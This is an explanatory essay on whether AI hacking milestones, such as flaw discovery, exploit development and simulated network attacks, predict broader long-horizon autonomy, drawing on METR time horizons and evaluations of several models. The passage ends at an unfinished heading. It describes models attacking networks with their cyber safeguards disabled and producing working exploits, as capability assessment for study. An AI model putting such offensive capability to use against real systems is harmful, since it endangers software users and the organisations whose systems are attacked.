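# Do AI Vulnerability Discovery Milestones Predict Broader Autonomous Capability?

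## What the milestones measure and what they are meant to predict

AI systems now find unknown flaws in widely used software, place high in hacking contests and break into simulated company networks without human help. A cyber milestone is a dated public result of this kind, such as a contest win, a real flaw found or a test passed for the first time. These milestones matter for computer security, and some forecasters also read them as an early sign of AI that can carry out long, independent work in fields far from hacking. Others think hacking is too unusual to support that inference.

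On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, broke into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. A forecaster with a date in mind for the first AI that can run a month-long research project unsupervised would have to decide whether this result should bring the date forward, and by how much. That depends on what sort of hacking the test measured, how one measures long independent work at all, and what it takes for one series of results to predict another.

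### Finding a flaw, exploiting it, attacking a network

Vulnerability discovery means finding a weakness in software that someone could misuse, and exploit development means turning a known weakness into a working attack. For example, discovery could be noticing a line of code that might let an outsider corrupt the computer's memory, and exploit development would be using that flaw to crash the program or run code the attacker chose. An attacker needs both, but a model can improve a lot at one and only a little at the other.

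That may have happened in April 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a clear jump in exploit development, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but could not tell whether discovery had jumped too. Companies that used the model did record far more flaws in their software, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Epoch AI also knew of no benchmark for finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough to separate the best models. (A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score near the maximum.) Exploit development and discovery do help each other, though. A working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real, which is probably part of why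 users of Mythos Preview saw few false positives.

Attacking a whole network takes more than either skill. Testers measure this ability on a cyber range, a simulated network in which an attack takes many linked steps across several machines. Ghanem (2025) explains in a talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, that an AI on the institute's ranges has to backtrack and to exploit in one part of the network a kind of weakness it discovered in another. Much of the work is reconnaissance, which is rare in hacking puzzles because human players find it dull. A model could conceivably be excellent at spotting a flaw in a file and still lose track of an attack after ten steps. "AI is getting better at hacking" therefore covers at least three different claims, and of the abilities they describe, attacking a network most resembles general autonomy.

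### Where the milestones come from

Contests are the oldest source. Most use capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), self-contained hacking puzzles that a contestant solves by retrieving a hidden string, which a machine can check. Contests also provide a human baseline, because the organisers know how many people solved each puzzle and how quickly. Ghanem sees two drawbacks. Players publish their solutions, so a puzzle reused later may partly test memory. The typical setup is also tiny, with a handful of connected machines that are visible to each other, hardly any false leads and no one watching for intruders.

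Bug bounties pay outsiders for reporting real vulnerabilities in software that people use. An accepted report is fairly convincing evidence of a real flaw, because the company judging it has to spend its own money and staff time on it. A bounty hunter's ranking is a less convincing measure of skill, since a high rank can also come from submitting many reports or choosing targets cleverly, and observers seldom know how much human help an AI system had.

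Laboratory tests give up some realism for control. The testers choose the tasks, the token budget (the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt) and the scaffold (the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts), and can keep them the same for every model. The tests themselves vary widely. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular used one suite for finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware, another for full attack workflows in which the model must plan and recover from failures midway, and a set of small, well-scoped tasks that test particular skills. Records on the small tasks and the full workflows are both called "cyber milestones", but the workflow records are much more relevant to forecasting autonomy.

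Another milestone is the number of flaws that AI finds in real software outside any contest or bounty, usually when a developer or its partners search for them. Many of these flaws are listed in public registers with a standard identifier, which makes them countable. This count is the most direct evidence that the ability matters outside the laboratory, but it is also the least controlled, because it rises when people spend more on searching, whether or not the models have improved. It also lags discovery, because registers take time to list a flaw, and this makes it harder to tell what came first.

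### Long tasks and long runs

Long-horizon agency is the ability to pursue a goal through a long task, planning and recovering from errors without human help. Run time alone is not a good measure of this ability. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's quickest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours 18 minutes, but that does not by itself establish that the model has a "horizon" of about five hours.

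The standard measure is the time horizon, developed by METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley. It measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to complete it. METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that the AI's own running time is not part of the measure. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a five-hour run may correspond to a much longer human job. A slow model that pursues dead ends could also spend five hours on an easy task. The length of the Zero Energy run is therefore not enough to give a time horizon. That would require knowing how long human experts take to carry out the same attack and how often the model succeeds at shorter and longer tasks.

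The quantity of work can mislead in the same way. If a model solves a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row, METR counts that as a one-hour task done a thousand times. It treats searching a ten-million-word text for specific details the same way, because the text could be divided among many searchers. METR's example of a properly long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that only make sense to someone who knows what they have already tried.

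Epoch AI points out that many searchers can often look for flaws in parallel. An AI project could therefore search a huge codebase for three weeks and find hundreds of flaws without doing any single task that METR would call longer than an hour or two. A network attack is harder to divide up, because the later steps depend on what the earlier ones found. Some flaws surely take long, connected work to find, but a count of flaws doesn't show which ones. So the count looks like weak evidence of long-horizon agency, and a completed cyber range looks considerably better.

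### How the time horizon works

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's method. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times them on each task. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, so a single very slow attempt counts for less than it would in an ordinary average. The original suite had 170 tasks. One of the shortest tasks, picking the shell script out of a list of four files, takes a person three seconds. An eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times as fast, and the longest tasks take about 30 hours.

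METR then sets each AI agent, meaning a model with its scaffold, to work on every task several times and records success or failure. Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer. The next step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here falls from 1 towards 0, to the success rate against the logarithm of task length. With logarithms to base 2, the formula is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

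Here t is the time a human expert needs for the task, β is how steeply success falls with each doubling of t, and h is the time horizon. The fit gives h and β for each agent. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the predicted probability of success is one half, which is why h is called the 50% time horizon.

Take an invented agent with h = 4 hours and β = 0.6. The curve gives these predictions:

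| Task length (human time) | Predicted success |
| --- | --- |
| 30 minutes | 86% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 2 hours | 65% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

Setting P to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon. The gap between log₂ h and log₂ t is then ln(4)/β, or about 2.3 doublings, which puts the 80% horizon at roughly 48 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap for real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. The 80% horizon, or a stricter one, is probably the better guide for anyone who wants to leave an AI to work unsupervised. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because estimating it would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

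AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast episode with a METR researcher, gives a time horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. A model with an even chance overall on tasks of a given length may still always solve some of them and never solve others. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

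When METR's time horizon is used as a forecast target, it matters that the people METR times are new to the task, like a new hire. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to make fixes to METR's own code as its maintainers did. An eight-hour horizon therefore represents much less than a day of an experienced employee's work. The tasks are also tidy and machine-gradable, and horizons differ greatly between domains.

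METR's task suite consists mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, so a model that gets better at hacking will score a somewhat longer time horizon even if its other abilities stay the same. Some of the correlation between cyber results and time horizons therefore comes from this overlap, and a fair test of prediction has to allow for it.

Some parts of the time-horizon scale are also easier to climb than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. It mostly does, but tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. A model that goes from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours,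 though both horizons grew tenfold. A sudden jump in the time horizon could just be a model passing through this range.

There are too few long tasks at the top of the scale. By May 2026 METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones.

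The time horizon became famous for its trend. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, and suspected that the pace had picked up since 2024. Newsroom America's account of the plot gives a doubling time of four months. As Nguyen and Fithian stress, METR doesn't use release dates to fit any model's horizon, so it observed the exponential growth rather than assuming it.

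The main alternative target is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI produces by combining many benchmarks into a single scale. It uses item-response theory, the statistical method behind many school and university exams, to estimate the difficulty of each test item and the ability of each model that best reproduce the observed results. The time horizon uses the same idea but measures difficulty by how long a task takes humans. Because the ECI doesn't use human times, it can include many benchmarks that nobody has timed humans on, but its scores are meaningful only relative to each other.

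Epoch AI also makes versions of its index for single domains. Its cyber version combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit development. Combining benchmarks can reveal differences between models that some individual tests miss. On the tests people first used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both models scored near the ceiling and looked about equal, but Mythos Preview came out well ahead once the index included newer, harder tests.

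### What a good leading indicator needs

Economists faced a similar forecasting problem in the 1930s. *The Forty-second Anniversary of the Leading Indicators* (Moore, 1979) describes how, in the late summer of 1937, as the American economy slid back into recession, the Treasury Secretary asked the National Bureau of Economic Research which statistics would best show when the recession was about to end. Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns had a list ready in six weeks.

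Mitchell and Burns (1938), in *Statistical Indicators of Cyclical Revivals*, dated each past recovery, then checked when each of 487 statistical series had turned upward relative to that date. They kept 71 that had been reasonably regular. Some tended to turn before the economy as a whole (leading indicators), some at about the same time (coincident indicators) and some afterwards (lagging indicators). In a later list by Moore, the length of the factory working week leads, employment coincides, and the interest rate on business loans lags. It makes sense that the working week leads, since an employer can add hours before committing to new staff. A coincident indicator is useful for confirming that a change has arrived, but it gives no warning.

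Mitchell and Burns wrote that an ideal indicator would cover at least half a century and lead every recovery by the same interval, preferably six months. They found no such series. Leads varied from cycle to cycle, and every long series that usually led sometimes lagged. Moore later tested a 1950 list of indicators on the recessions after 1948, which could not have influenced the selection. The leading series led at 89% of peaks and 71% of troughs, compared with 80% and 81% in the older data. That record is respectable, and it is persuasive because the data were new. When you search hundreds of series for those that best fit the past, some will rank at the top by luck.

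Leading indicators can give false alarms. Moore's leading index fell in 1951–52, 1962–63 and 1966–67, and no recession followed. The equivalent in AI would be a big jump in hacking ability with no unusual progress elsewhere in the following months. Indicators can also stop being useful. Inner tube production was on the original list of indicators because it responded quickly to car sales and tyre repairs, but tubeless tyres made it useless. A saturated cyber benchmark has much the same problem. Mitchell and Burns concluded that nobody should rely on one series or a few, however good their record.

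The analogy with business cycles is loose because economies turn up and down, which gives turning points to compare, while AI scores mostly just rise. Any two rising lines will correlate well whether or not one predicts the other, so the evidence has to come from timing. Cyber results would have to pass some threshold, or pull away from their trend, before general results do the same. Since a new model's hacking skill and general skill arrive on the same day, a true lead of several months means that an earlier model reaches the cyber mark and a later model reaches the general one. A mere difference in publication dates can be mistaken for a lead, because METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, sometimes publishes long after it starts, and skips some releases altogether.

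An indicator that moves early and consistently, with few false alarms, may still be worthless if the forecaster already knew what it shows. For this reason, Banerjee, Marcellino and Masten, in *Leading Indicators for Euro Area Inflation and GDP Growth*, compared each candidate indicator with a forecast that used only past values of the variable being forecast. For AI, the corresponding baseline is to extend the trend in time horizons, or in the ECI, and ignore cyber results. Cyber milestones would have to improve on that forecast. A high correlation between cyber scores and general scores does not show that they would, and a very high one would, if anything, leave the cyber scores with less to add.

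## The case that hacking progress predicts wider autonomy

Anyone who reads hacking results as a sign of wider autonomy needs a reason, beyond correlation, why progress in one should carry over to the other. The usual argument goes like this:

1. Finding unknown flaws in a large program takes planning, tool use, persistence and recovery from error.
2. AI models gained this ability because they improved in general, and not because anyone trained them to hack.
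3. The same improvement should therefore show up in other long tasks.

People draw two conclusions from progress in hacking. The weaker is that cyber results confirm general AI progress as it happens. The stronger is that they show it earlier than other measures do, because a hack is easy to check and AI companies test for dangerous abilities first.

### How much of hacking is long, independent work

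*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic used the model to search open-source software for vulnerabilities. Each agent got a copy of a program and a short prompt asking it to find a vulnerability. It read the code, guessed where a weakness might be, ran the program to test the guess, and repeated this until it found a flaw or concluded there was none. In almost all the successful cases, nobody intervened after the first prompt. Developers have audited much of this code for decades, so most guesses are presumably wrong, and an agent has to abandon bad ones to make progress. That skill also seems useful in a long research project.

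Each agent did only a small part of the search, though, and much of the persistence came from the people who paid for repeated attempts. The best-known find, a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, came out of about a thousand runs that together cost under $20,000. The run that found it cost under $50. Anthropic also started each agent on a different file to get a variety of results, so no agent had to keep track of the whole search.

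Developing an exploit requires more of a single run than finding a flaw does, because later steps depend on earlier ones. Carlini and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous top model, try to turn flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into working exploits, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked Mythos Preview for a working attack in the evening and had one by morning. So the claim that hacking takes planning and recovery from error seems much better supported for exploit development than for discovery.

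AISI openly treats hacking tasks as evidence about autonomy. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it explains that it tracks cyber time horizons because they offer "a measure of AI autonomy" from which one can draw trends. AISI builds them much as METR does, but uses only hacking tasks, an 80% success rate and a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's suite.

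That proviso limits what "autonomy" means here. AISI calls its suite narrow and describes software engineering, METR's main subject, as a related but broader skillset. It notes that its doubling time is close to METR's, which is the sort of agreement the weaker version predicts, but it doesn't use its hacking results to forecast progress in any other field. AISI measures how far a model can get in hacking without help, which doesn't show whether the model could get equally far in accounting or chemistry.

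### By-product or target?

The claim that hacking skill was a by-product comes mostly from Anthropic's statement of 7 April 2026. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview in these skills, and called them "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". They added that whatever makes the model better at patching flaws also makes it better at exploiting them.

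AI companies train their models heavily on programming, and learning to fix bugs also teaches a model to recognise them. If hacking skill is mainly a by-product of this training, it should predict progress in other software work much better than progress in law or biology.

Some people doubt even the narrow claim. Beren (2026), in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, suspects that Anthropic trained the model directly on cyberattacks through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and the training strengthens whatever led to success. The post offers two main reasons:

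- The gains were uneven. They were huge in hacking, substantial in software engineering and smaller in most other areas, and some existing models still beat Mythos Preview on particular tests. Making a model bigger tends to produce broad, modest gains, while sudden spikes usually come from targeted training.
- Hacking suits this kind of training almost perfectly, since judging whether an attack worked is far easier than devising one. Anthropic had also been testing its models' hacking for safety reasons, so it probably had suitable practice environments ready.

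Beren has no inside information, calls the post highly speculative, and doesn't discuss Anthropic's denial from four days earlier. The uneven profile is evidence, but it doesn't distinguish well between the two accounts, because a modest gain in general reliability could also produce a spike if hacking takes many steps in a row.

Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, provides a better test. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the company says that it intentionally avoided training this model on cyber tasks, as it had with its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 compares both with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview:

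| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open-source targets in which the model found at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Complete exploits on those targets | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Complete exploits of known Firefox flaws, in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios solved (nine scenarios) | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the number of Firefox exploits rose sixfold and the share of targets with a crash doubled. If Anthropic's account of the training is accurate, deliberate cyber training explains neither increase. This seems to be the best public evidence for the by-product claim. It is considerably stronger than the original statement about Mythos Preview because Anthropic described a training choice it made for two consecutive models and published both models' scores.

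The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 is harder to interpret. They are level at finding flaws but far apart at exploiting them. Anthropic has not disclosed whether Mythos 5 had any cyber training. In his review *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attributes part of the gap to the training that Opus 5 didn't get, but he suspects that model size matters too. Results on network attacks are mixed. AISI tested an early version of Opus 5 on its cyber ranges and judged it about as capable as Mythos 5 at attacking small, weakly defended networks, but Irregular's multi-stage scenarios (the last row of the table) show a clear gap.

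In the April 2026 milestone, the jump that Epoch AI could confirm for Mythos Preview was in exploit development, the skill where a model without cyber training lags most. The year's most famous cyber result may therefore be one of the less reliable guides to general ability. Vulnerability discovery looks more like a by-product of general ability, but it is the skill that depends least on long, connected work.

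### What companies have and haven't disclosed

Even the Opus 5 comparison relies on Anthropic's own account. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a DeepLearning.AI article on the launch, lists the model's size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. The system card does mention public web data and synthetic data generated by other models. Public web data presumably includes a lot of writing about security. Anthropic doesn't specify which models generated the synthetic data, so Opus 5 could conceivably have learned some useful habits from a model with different training. In the card, Anthropic says only that the cyber skill "likely" comes from general improvement.

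Companies can also try to limit a model's hacking skill. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said it had experimented during training with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber abilities. The announcement gave no figure for how well this worked, but the attempt only makes sense if hacking skill is at least partly separable from other abilities. Opus 4.7 still improved on its predecessor in software engineering.

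OpenAI has pursued cyber skill more directly. According to SecurityBrief Asia, the company says it trained GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to identify software vulnerabilities. It later built GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised model for trusted defenders, and released an improved version in June 2026. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.5-Cyber to Help Defenders Patch Security Flaws* (2026) quotes OpenAI calling it the company's strongest model yet for finding and helping patch flaws. OpenAI would have less reason to build such a model if general improvement were enough, although a specialised version may differ partly in which requests it accepts. Either way, a record set by GPT-5.5-Cyber is weaker evidence of general progress than the same record set by Opus 5.

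A better scaffold is another possible cause. Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs* credits the progress of 2025 to better reasoning, longer context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and purpose-built tools. Better reasoning and longer context would help with most long tasks, but a tool that confirms program crashes would help with hardly any of them. Carlini and colleagues used the same simple scaffold with Mythos Preview as in their earlier searches, so better tooling is unlikely to explain that particular jump.

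### From hacking to the rest of work

Daniel Miessler, a security writer, drew the broadest conclusion on the day of Anthropic's announcement. In *We're Getting the Wrong Message from Mythos*, Miessler (2026) assumes that nobody trained the model for security: "It's that good at cyber because it's that good at everything." Mythos Preview can chain several minor flaws into a serious one, which by his estimate far fewer than 1% of security experts have ever done. He argues that a system that can do that should have little trouble with the emails, analysis and reports that fill most office jobs, so its effect on work in general matters more than its effect on security.

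The argument is weakest in assuming that a skill rare among people is hard for AI. Few people can chain flaws together, but few have spent years learning to, and it may be easier for a model than writing a report that a particular manager will accept. METR found that GPT-5 always solved some tasks of a given length and never solved others, which is a reason not to rank tasks' difficulty for AI by how hard they look to humans.

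Miessler also predicted that within six months to a year, very cheap models would do knowledge work almost as well as Mythos Preview. Less than four months later, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 led on GDPval-AA, a test of professional knowledge work, at half the price of its best general-access model, Fable 5. The prediction looks right, though it is debatable whether Opus 5 is "very cheap". But Opus 5 still trailed Mythos 5 in hacking, so a forecaster who ranked models by their cyber scores would have put the wrong one first on GDPval-AA.

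Mythos Preview also improved outside hacking. In its system card, Anthropic (2026) reported a "striking leap" over Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* treats this general gain as more worrying than the cyber gain, because Anthropic seemed to have made at least half a year's normal progress in two months. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that the model was no better at biology than the last one and was "tuned to particular things". The general gain and Marcus's objection are compatible, because a model can improve on most tests, especially those its makers cared about, without improving on a few others.

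The most useful reading for a forecaster comes from Mowshowitz, who argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos Preview crossed a threshold beyond which its hacking became dangerous, but did not break the overall trend after accounting for the time that had passed and Anthropic's renewed ability to make bigger models work. He acknowledges that being able to use bigger models again is "effectively a trend break", and that Mythos Preview rose above the line through earlier Claude models on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ramez Naam replied that Claude had only gone from well behind OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead of them. Mowshowitz still prefers to compare Mythos Preview with earlier Claude models, because the weaknesses that lowered their scores on the index should have lowered its score too.

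A little arithmetic shows how hacking could cross a threshold without any break underneath. Take an invented attack that needs 20 steps in a row, where a failure at any step ends the attempt. The chance of finishing is the chance of getting one step right, raised to the 20th power:

| Success at each step | Success at the whole attack |
| --- | --- |
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

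A model whose reliability on each step improves steadily from 80% to 99% goes from almost never completing a long attack to usually completing it. Real agents can retry, so their success rate rises less sharply, but the pattern holds. The date on which a model first completes such an attack therefore shows roughly how reliable it has become, but very little about how fast it is improving. A forecaster who was already tracking reliability should not change the expected date of month-long autonomous research much because of the milestone alone.

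But this kind of reliability would help with any long chain of steps, so other fields may have similar thresholds not far ahead. Mowshowitz thinks automated AI research could easily be one of those fields, and could arrive suddenly in practice even if the underlying ability grows smoothly.

### Why hacking results might come first

If general improvement drives everything, hacking and other long tasks should improve together, so there is no reason yet to expect hacking to improve first. Supporters of the stronger version, in which hacking does improve first, add that hacks are easy to check and that companies are eager to look for dangerous abilities.

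Companies do test for hacking ability early. OpenAI has said that it plans and evaluates as though each new model could reach "High" cyber capability, the level at which its safety framework requires extra safeguards. Anthropic gave AISI an early version of Opus 5 to test on AISI's cyber ranges before release, so hacking is among the first things outsiders test a new model on. But Anthropic published Opus 5's cyber and general scores on the same day, in the same document. At best, early testing lets people learn about hacking ability sooner, which does not mean that hacking ability itself develops before wider autonomy.

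OpenAI's thresholds offer some support for the idea that cyber capability arrives before broader autonomy. The company treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with High cyber capability, but judged that it fell short of High on AI self-improvement. However, OpenAI made the cyber decision as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The two thresholds also may not be equally demanding, so the model could have reached the cyber threshold first only because it was easier to meet.

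The stronger version's reasons for expecting hacking to come first are also reasons to doubt that hacking ability was a by-product, and the stronger version relies on the by-product claim to connect hacking to other capabilities. If a machine can quickly check whether a hack worked, a company can train on hacking as easily as it can test for it. And if companies build hacking tests early for safety reasons, they also have training environments early, which Beren suspects happened at Anthropic.

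Beren's account allows a different kind of forecast. It holds that models have a lot of unused capacity, which focused training can quickly bring out in any field where success is checkable. This had already happened in mathematics and programming contests, and then in software engineering, before it happened in hacking. A jump in hacking would then suggest that other checkable fields could jump soon after a company decides to work on them. This forecast is useful, but it depends on companies' plans and helps little in predicting progress on work that nobody can check quickly.

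Hacking scores are harder to interpret when developers deliberately limit cyber training. Anthropic kept cyber tasks out of training for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, so those models' cyber scores partly reflect company policy. If other developers do the same with their public models, hacking results could lag behind general ability.

### What would count against each version

The weaker version would be doubtful if, in tests with fixed scaffolds and token budgets, hacking scores repeatedly jumped while performance on other long tasks stayed on trend. One such case could be an accident or a single targeted training run, but several would be hard to explain that way. Beren's post predicts that existing open models, given hacking-specific training, could probably match Mythos Preview's cyber skill by about April 2027. Training such a model would be a good test. If it does not improve at other long tasks,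 a cyber milestone from a company that keeps its training secret will be very weak evidence of wider autonomy.

The case would also be weaker if a model improved greatly on long tasks in other fields but not at hacking, even though its developer was not limiting its hacking ability. Opus 5 does not fit this pattern, because its hacking improved a great deal even without cyber training. Proof that Anthropic had trained Mythos Preview heavily on cyberattacks would weaken the claim that its hacking ability was a by-product, though hacking and general scores might still rise together because companies work on both.

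All of this would also hurt the stronger version, which could fail on timing alone. It would be wrong if the first model to pass a cyber milestone usually passed the comparable general milestone too, or if an earlier model had already passed the general one. A run of false alarms would also count heavily against it. Opus 5 already fits it poorly, because it took the lead in coding and knowledge work without ever having led in hacking.

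## The case that hacking is a special kind of task

Someone can accept all of these results and still doubt that skill at hacking predicts much about other work. On this view, language models became good at hacking early because it suits them better than most long jobs do.

### Why hacking suits language models

Thomas Ptacek spent 15 years finding and exploiting vulnerabilities for a living. In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026), he predicts that AI agents will soon replace most human vulnerability research, and writes: "You can't design a better problem for an LLM agent than exploitation research." (An LLM is a large language model.) The list below combines his reasons with two that his essay only implies, the third and the fifth:

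1. A machine can check the result. A working attack does something the program is supposed to prevent, so a simple test can tell whether it succeeded.
2. Attempts can run in parallel. Agents don't get bored, and a hundred copies can search all night.
3. One success is enough. If 59 attempts out of 60 find nothing, the only loss is the cost of running them.
4. The material is text, most of it well documented. Before a model sees its target, it has already learned from vast amounts of source code and from the published literature on known types of flaw.
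5. No other people need persuading. A manager with a good plan still has to win over colleagues, but a working exploit is its own proof.

In a blog post, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) summarized Ptacek's explanation as baked-in knowledge, pattern matching and brute force.

Ptacek also argues that many flaws survived only because few skilled people ever looked for them. Experts learned obscure details of web browsers because browsers are valuable targets, but they rarely bothered with routers or printers. When an AI finds a flaw in neglected software, the main cause may be that expert attention is no longer scarce. That matters a lot for security but is weak evidence that the AI could manage a difficult project.

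The most capable researcher Ptacek consulted agreed that agents would produce working attacks on nearly everything, but expected those attacks to be variations on well-documented themes. The researcher was unsure whether agents could reproduce techniques that nobody has written down. Mozilla's experience, which Epoch AI cites, fits this view. Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, but the model found no entirely new classes of flaw. Forecasters should therefore discount hacking results somewhat when predicting how well AI will do research that depends on new ideas.

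Ptacek was writing about the future of computer security and drew no conclusion about general autonomy. The sceptical argument combines his list with the claim that most long jobs lack several of the features on it.

### Sixty attempts and twenty steps

If a hypothetical model has a 5% chance of finding a flaw each time it searches a program, the chance that 60 independent attempts all fail is 0.95 to the 60th power, or about 5%. The chance of at least one success is therefore about 95%.

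By contrast, a job of 20 steps that must all work, with a 95% chance at each, succeeds only about 36% of the time. The general formulas are:

P(at least one success in n attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

P(success at all n steps) = p^n

| n | At least one success in n attempts, at 5% each | Success at all n steps, at 95% each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 20 | 64% | 36% |
| 60 | 95% | 5% |

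A model that fails 19 times out of 20 can look excellent in a search, because extra attempts raise the chance of success. On a long job, extra steps lower that chance, so even a model that fails only once in 20 steps can look poor.

A search for a flaw may also take many steps, so a fairer comparison uses the same 20-step job for both ways of working. To have a 95% chance of completing the job at least once in 60 attempts, with a reliable check at the end, a model needs only a 5% chance on each attempt, which requires about 86% reliability at each step. To have the same 95% chance with a single attempt, it would need 99.7% reliability at each step. An announcement that an AI completed the job could describe a model with a 14% error rate per step or one with a 0.3% error rate, so success through many attempts is weak evidence that a model can complete a long chain of steps in one attempt.

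The 95% figure depends heavily on the attempts being independent, and attempts by one model usually aren't, because they share its blind spots. Suppose the model has a 10% chance per attempt of finding the flaw in half of all programs and no chance in the other half. Its average is still 5%, but 60 attempts on each program will succeed on only about half of them. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a reason to expect this pattern in a footnote to the forum version of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). ("SWE" is software engineering.) He writes that success rates mostly reflect differences between tasks, and to a lesser extent random failure on the same task. Shared blind spots matter less to someone who will accept any flaw in any program than to someone who has to get into one particular system.

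The steps of a long job aren't independent either. An early mistake can spoil everything after it, which lowers the chance of finishing below 36%, while recovering from errors raises it. If the model can detect a failed step and retry it once with the same 95% chance of success, its reliability per step rises to 99.75% and its chance of finishing all 20 steps to 95%. A job that allows quick checks along the way can therefore be long without being very hard. Parallel search also depends on checking. Without it, somebody would have to find the three or so good reports among those produced by the 60 attempts.

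In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) looked in METR's data for signs that models recover from mistakes. If a model ran a constant risk of failure throughout a task, its 80% time horizon would be about 0.3 times its 50% horizon. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 fit that pattern. For the best models from GPT-4 to Mythos, the ratio is about 0.2, and for people it is 0.04. A lower ratio means the risk of failure falls as the task goes on, as one would expect of workers who learn on the job and correct their mistakes.

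The ratio has stayed near 0.2 since GPT-4, while the 50% horizon has grown 240-fold, from 4 minutes to 16 hours. Mineault and colleagues conclude that models have improved by making fewer errors per step, without getting closer to how humans recover from errors. That conclusion is less certain than the measurements, because a mixture of tasks that a model always solves and tasks that it never solves would also lower the ratio, even if the model never recovered from anything.

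The argument that hacking is a special kind of task is strong for vulnerability discovery and exploit development, but much weaker for attacks on a defended network, where an agent may not get repeated attempts. Sean Heelan's *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* sets two conditions for a task on which more spending reliably increases success. An agent must be able to search for solutions without human help, and it must have a fast, accurate, automatic way to check them. Heelan calls exploit development the ideal case, because a test environment is easy to build, the necessary tools are well understood and checking is straightforward. The agent can also search offline and use only the finished exploit. Inside someone else's live network, a wrong move can alert the defenders and end the operation. Heelan compares this with running a company's production systems,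 where an agent can't try again after deleting the main database.

### Marcus on Mythos

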